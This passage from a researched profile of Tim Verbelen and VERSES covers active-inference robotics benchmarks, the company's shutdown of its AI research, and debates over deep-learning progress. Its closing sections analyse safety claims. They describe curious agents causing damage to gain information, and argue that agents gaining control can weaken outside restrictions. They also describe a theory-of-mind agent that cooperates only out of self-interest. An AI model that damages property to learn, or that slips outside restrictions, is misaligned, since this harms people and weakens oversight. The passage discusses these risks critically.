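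Neither VERSES nor Soothsayer has stated who paid for the review. The report lists Varun Agrawal as a research assistant at Verses, but the VERSES press release places Agrawal at Soothsayer. The rerun is good evidence that VERSES's code produces the published scores, but it could not show whether AXIOM would do as well in games that someone else had designed. Other groups can test this because VERSES released the code for both the agent and the games.

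TipRanks' *VERSES announces third party recognition for digital brain* reports two outside comments, neither of which is an independent test. WIRED's Will Knight highlighted AXIOM's "impressive efficiency", and François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark, spoke to the magazine about the approach's general goals.

### A robot that tidies the house

The robot work was closer to Verbelen's own field. He is the last author of *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks* (Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with a group that included two of his former doctoral students. The system controls a simulated Fetch robot, which has a wheeled base, a seven-joint arm and a gripper. VERSES advertised it as "multi-agent", but the paper describes a single agent with several stacked generative models. The actions that one level chooses become the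 preferences of the level below.

Suppose the robot has to take an apple from the fridge to the table.

1. The top level keeps track of whether the robot is at the fridge, at the table or somewhere else, and of where the apple is. It decides that the robot should go to the fridge.
2. A route planner works out points along the way. Here the team used A*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths, instead of active inference.
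3. At the fridge, another model chooses a direction from which to reach for the apple. If the gripper comes away empty, it tries a different direction.
4. The lowest level controls the wheels and the arm together and keeps the robot clear of obstacles. It reads their positions from a three-dimensional map that the robot builds with its colour and depth cameras.

The lowest level moves the robot by giving it an expectation that its body does not yet meet. If $\mu$ is where the robot believes its hand is and $\mu^*$ is the goal, the controller expects the hand to move with velocity

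$$f = \kappa(\mu^* - \mu)$$

With $\kappa = 2$ per second, a hand half a metre from the apple should move at one metre per second, and a hand 10 centimetres away at 0.2. The joint sensors initially measure different motion. The controller commands the motors to reduce this prediction error, so the hand slows smoothly as it arrives. Obstacles repel the arm when it gets too close.

The new part is that the arm passes its errors on to the base. If the apple is 30 centimetres out of reach, the arm cannot remove the error alone, so the wheels move the robot closer. Earlier systems often parked the base before using the arm, and failed if the base was in a bad place.

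The team tested the robot on the Habitat benchmark, which has three household tasks in simulated apartments. TidyHouse requires moving five objects. PrepareGroceries involves taking two objects out of an open fridge and putting another one in. SetTable requires fetching a bowl from a closed drawer and an apple from a closed fridge. If the robot fails at one stage, all later stages count as failures too.

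The strongest competing method came from *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (Gu, Chaplot and colleagues, 2022). It trained seven separate skills by reinforcement learning, for 100 million steps each, and a planner then ran them in a fixed order. Pezzato and colleagues also compared their robot with a single network trained on each whole task, which did worse.

| Task | Pezzato and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
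|---|---|---|
| TidyHouse | 72.5% | 71% |
| PrepareGroceries | 77% | 64% |
| SetTable | 50% | 29% |
| Average | 66.5% | 54.7% |

The system's lead in TidyHouse is small enough to be chance, but its lead in the other two tasks is substantial. It achieved these results without the hundreds of millions of practice steps. The Robot Report's *VERSES multi-agent robotics model works without pre-training* (2025) repeated the company's statement that the system needed no pre-training.

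People supplied much of what the robot would otherwise have learned in training. The researchers wrote each skill as a fixed sequence of goals and tuned it by hand over a few episodes. For the fridge, the goals included pulling the handle along an arc, pushing the half-open door from behind, and closing it afterwards. They also gave the robot a floor map and data on whether drawers and doors were open. Grasping was easy for both systems because any object within 15 centimetres snapped to the gripper. Pezzato and colleagues acknowledged most of this and planned to remove the map and the door information in later work.

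The comparison also does not show why the robot won. The robot could retry a failed grasp, while the planner of Gu and colleagues continued despite the failure, and retrying is especially useful when one failure ruins the rest of the task. The team did not test the robot without retries. The rival system was also almost three years old by then, although Pezzato and colleagues still considered it the best on this benchmark.

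Verbelen had wanted robots to seek out the data they lacked, but this one had a map and known object positions, so exploring would have gained it very little. The result does show that active inference works well for coordinating a robot's body and recovering from mistakes. Pezzato and colleagues left exploration for future work, but VERSES had little time left to pursue it.

### VERSES stops its AI research

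VERSES had hardly any income to pay for this work. The Robot Report wrote in August 2025 that the company's latest quarterly results showed revenue of $115,939, a loss of $9.4 million and $3.2 million in cash.

On 3 November 2025, VERSES announced layoffs, furloughs and delayed salaries for executives, and a share sale it valued at 14 million Canadian dollars. The money was to arrive in instalments, starting with 700,000 dollars. On 16 January 2026, the company announced that it was cutting about half its staff. The founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, resigned in February. VERSES cited "personal reasons" in its 10 February announcement and made David Scott interim chief executive.

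VERSES announced on 18 June 2026 that it would stop AI research and development and look for other business opportunities. The board gave commercial reasons: limited capital, conditions in the capital markets, the state of the product, and the time it would take to sell it and earn revenue. VERSES did not blame the results of the research. Scott said the company had spent four months trying to raise money, merge, or sell assets without closing a deal.

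Friston resigned as chief scientist, and the company gave no reason. The president, James Hendrickson, and the chief technology officer, Hari Thiruvengada, also resigned. According to the release, the two disagreed with the board about matters including pay practices, such as "the non-payment of earned wages" to some employees on the US payroll.

VERSES did not mention Verbelen in the June announcement. In March, Lanillos (2026), in *[CfP] 7th Int. Conf. on Active Inference IWAI2026 @CSIC, Madrid, Spain* still listed him under VERSES as a member of the organising committee for that October's meeting. He may therefore have kept his job through the January cuts, although such lists are not always up to date. His current post is not publicly documented.

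## What has Verbelen argued in public about AI?

In public, Verbelen has talked mostly about how AI systems should learn and hardly at all about the dangers of AI. His main platform has been the International Workshop on Active Inference (IWAI), which he started while at Ghent.

### A workshop for agents without reward

In his interview with VERSES, Verbelen says he started a workshop because his group had results on active inference but no good place to submit them, since reinforcement learning researchers did not know what to make of an agent that had no reward. In 2020 a professor in his building was due to host ECML, a European machine learning conference, in Ghent, so Verbelen proposed holding the workshop alongside it. The pandemic moved the first two editions online.

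The first in-person meeting, in Grenoble in 2022, lasted one day and took place in what Verbelen calls "the tiniest room of the venue". The organisers agreed to run the next one themselves, and after an awkward silence Verbelen volunteered. The web page for that edition, the *4th International Workshop on Active Inference* (IWAI, 2023), lists him as general chair and Dhoedt and Van de Maele as in charge of local arrangements. He remembers 50 to 60 people coming to Ghent for it.

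Attendance roughly doubled the next year. Around 130 people attended the 2024 meeting in Oxford, and 17 full papers and 33 posters were selected from 54 submissions, according to *Preface*, a foreword that Verbelen co-wrote (Buckley, Cialfi and colleagues, 2025). VERSES's *Reflections on International Workshop on Active Inference 2025* (2025) gives 176 attendees and 76 papers for Montreal in October 2025. VERSES also lists 120 attendees and 54 papers for Oxford. Since 54 is the number of submissions to Oxford, the 76 for Montreal may include rejected work too.

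VERSES sponsored both meetings, and three of the nine members of the 2025 organising committee, including Verbelen, worked there. Much of the programme had little to do with building AI. The Montreal talks and posters covered psychosis, stuttering and meditation as well as robots.

The session closest to a public debate on AI was "The Future of AI", a conversation between Gary Marcus and Karl Friston on 17 October 2025. The programme, IWAI's *International Workshop on Active Inference* (2025), lists Verbelen as moderator. According to VERSES's chief technology officer, Marcus took a clear position on generative AI, while Friston held that every kind of model has its place. VERSES's account does not include Verbelen's opinion. Lanillos did not list Verbelen among the five confirmed speakers for the October 2026 meeting in Madrid, and it is unclear whether Verbelen attended.

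### Frozen models and curious agents

In the interview, which VERSES published about five years after the first workshop, Verbelen says that developers feed current AI systems a lot of data and then "lock in the weights", the numbers that a neural network learns in training. He compares the result to a reflex, because the system responds to an input with whatever the training data make most likely. He says an active inference agent would instead keep sampling the world to update its model, so it would adapt when its surroundings changed. He expects such agents to be "genuinely curious" and to look for ways to reduce their uncertainty.

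Verbelen applied the same argument to robots in his 2025 talk. According to his abstract, the usual methods need vast amounts of data for each task and cope badly with unfamiliar situations. A robot with a suitable generative model would handle perception, planning and control in one process, by continually revising its beliefs about the world and its own body. He says this would lead to open-ended behaviour driven by the robot's own curiosity.

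When he was also asked why active inference had remained a small field, Verbelen gave two reasons. One was the difficulty of Friston's early papers, which newer textbooks and a software library called pymdp have since eased. The other was the success of deep learning, which "sucked a lot of air out of the room". He added, "Now it's reaching a plateau and people are looking for other stuff."

### Did deep learning reach a plateau?

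Verbelen gave no measure for this plateau, and he may partly have meant a plateau in enthusiasm. The chairs of the Montreal workshop shared his view, writing in their welcome that the hype around generative AI was running into the technology's "fundamental limitations".

The remark has turned out wrong, judging by what the models can do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tracks progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold each year. It was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

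Progress also seems to have sped up since about the time of the interview. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises another METR study, which estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

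These gains are uneven. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents do substantially worse when their work is judged as a whole instead of by an automatic check. The November tests included some open-ended work, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the evaluations the models designed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

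Robotics offers the best remaining argument for Verbelen's side. De Vries argues that language models rival human experts at processing documents and writing code, while a team of toddlers would probably beat the world champion humanoid robots at football. But this gap doesn't show that either kind of system has plateaued, and de Vries offers no benchmark comparison to show that active inference would close it. The attendance at Montreal suggests Verbelen was right that people were looking for alternatives, but there were too few investors among them to keep VERSES's research going.

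### Learning after deployment

Verbelen could be right about frozen weights even if deep learning keeps advancing, and more people agree with him on this point. foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, sees no sign of AI hitting a wall but still names continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release, as a breakthrough that might speed up progress further. 极客公园's *Sutton、OpenAI 联创押注的持续学习，有中国团队带着模型进场了* (2026) describes continual learning as a bet shared by an OpenAI co-founder and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. So the complaint about frozen models does not by itself favour active inference over learning from reward.

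Continual learning was still an active research problem by late 2026, but the comparison with a reflex understates what current systems can do. A deployed language model takes in users' feedback, retrieved documents and the results of the tools it runs, as 科技行者's *大模型也会"用进废退* (2026) describes. It can use all of this within a task without changing its weights. An agent that runs a program to find out why it crashes is already acting to reduce uncertainty, but it cannot build what it learns into its weights as it goes.

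Not all of Verbelen's own agents pass this test either. The Ghent warehouse robot's networks did all their learning beforehand. AXIOM, which keeps learning as it plays, comes much closer to his description, though so far only in small games.

Newer evidence on exploration comes from IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), which reports that the company Induction Labs trained a model on experience the model had discovered for itself, and that it outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a held-out benchmark of work in a computer terminal. This supports Verbelen's belief that agents should choose what to learn from, at least on one benchmark. It has no bearing on frozen weights, because developers can freeze a model that has explored like any other.

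### What an inspector can see

Verbelen takes no position on alignment, catastrophic risk or regulation in the interview, the abstract of his talk or his 2025 paper on agents that model one another. But his employer, VERSES, describes its agents in its *R&D Overview* as "auditable by design", because developers have explicit access to what an agent believes, and lists "intrinsic safety" among their qualities.

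The claim about auditing has some merit. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, including Friston, argue in their 2026 paper *Active Inference* that an observer can inspect an agent's beliefs, preferences, predictions and plans separately, and so reconstruct why it acted. Their example is a T-shaped maze with cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other. Either arm is equally likely to hold the cheese, and an agent that enters an arm is stuck there. A cue at the foot of the T shows which arm has the cheese. The agent plans only one step ahead.

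Suppose the designer sets the prior preferences at 0.5 for cheese, 0.02 for the shock and 0.24 for each of the two possible cues. Entering an arm then has an expected free energy $G$ of 2.30. Looking at the cue has a $G$ of 1.43 − 0.69 = 0.73, where 0.69 is the value of learning where the cheese is. The agent chooses the action with the lower $G$, so it looks first. If the designer had instead set 0.7 for cheese and 0.1 for everything else, entering an arm would have a $G$ of 1.33 and looking at the cue 1.61, so the agent would enter an arm without looking. An inspector who saw this could check that the agent's beliefs were correct and trace the choice to its preferences, but nobody can look up such numbers in a large neural network that learned from reward.

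But the inspector cannot tell from the model that 0.1 was the wrong number for a shock. Wilson and colleagues argue that when an agent behaves oddly, the fault lies in its beliefs, its preferences or its model's assumptions, and never in the way it decides. That helps explain an accident afterwards, but preventing one still requires somebody to choose good preferences, which is the same problem as writing a good reward function.

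The maze is also easy to read because people wrote the model and labelled its parts. An inspector could print the 128 learned numbers in the Ghent warehouse robot's belief and still not know what they represent. AXIOM's objects and motions are easier to interpret. But Verbelen wants agents to keep learning, and the more an agent learns, the sooner any inspection of it goes out of date.

### Curiosity and control

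An agent that values information may do damage to get it. In some of AXIOM's games, the only harm from curiosity was lost points, but a robot in a kitchen might learn how strong a glass is by dropping it. A designer who foresees this can give broken glass a very low preference. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only information about things the agent has preferences over. This would reduce idle curiosity, but the robot might then be most curious about the things it is supposed to avoid.

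They also argue that exploring gives an agent more control over its surroundings. They measure control by "empowerment", which in the maze is $\log_2 n$ bits for an agent with $n$ actions whose results it can tell apart. At the start, going left and going right look the same to the agent because either may lead to cheese or a shock, so it has two distinct options, visiting the cue or entering an arm, and an empowerment of 1 bit. Inside an arm it has one option and 0 bits. After seeing the cue it has three options and 1.58 bits.

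Wilson and colleagues conclude that as agents gain control, outside restrictions become less effective and people have to govern the agents by shaping their preferences. If they are right, that is a problem for "intrinsic safety", because curiosity would weaken outside safeguards and make safety depend more on preferences that may be wrong. But the evidence is thin. The maze has three actions, the researchers fixed the agent's beliefs by hand, and they did not test any method of governance. They also had to simplify the maze, because in the standard version empowerment is at its maximum from the start.

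### Agents that model one another

VERSES also claimed that agents interact more safely when they "understand and model each other". Verbelen has worked on this himself. He is the last of five authors on *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025), which describes an agent with a "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others believe and want.

The agent keeps its own beliefs separate from its estimate of what the other agent believes. To plan a move, it predicts what the other agent would probably do given that agent's beliefs and goals. It scores its own possible moves against each of those actions, predicts what both agents would then see, and repeats the process for later steps. It then averages over the other agent's likely choices and picks a move.

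Pitliya and colleagues tried this on a three-by-three grid. In one task, two agents had to swap opposite corners, and if they met on the same square they were stuck for good. Two ordinary agents headed through the centre and collided. When one of them had theory of mind, it expected the other to take the centre and went around. In the other task, both agents knew of the same apple, which only one could eat. Ordinary agents both went for it. The agent with theory of mind left it to the other and searched a different square, where it found another apple.

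These are demonstrations more than measurements, since Pitliya and colleagues illustrate how the runs went and leave averages over many runs to future work. The agent was given the other agent's goals and a fixed model of how the other behaves, so it did not have to learn either. The ordinary agents assumed that the other would move at random, which made them easy to improve on. The computation required also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

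The agent's reason for cooperating matters most for safety. Its score includes only its own preferences. It avoided the collision because being stuck would have kept it from its goal, and it gave up the apple because it expected to lose the race. An agent that expected to win could use the same reasoning to reach the apple first. The team tested only tasks in which the two agents' goals were largely compatible, and named direct conflict as a subject for later research.

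*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) builds on this line of work by adding a term to the agent's expected free energy that gives weight to the other agent's welfare. In its simulations, learning about the other agent during play helped cooperation modestly in borderline cases but could not replace that term. The paper also discusses how much of the result depends on active inference, since any Bayesian agent that models itself and others might do the same.
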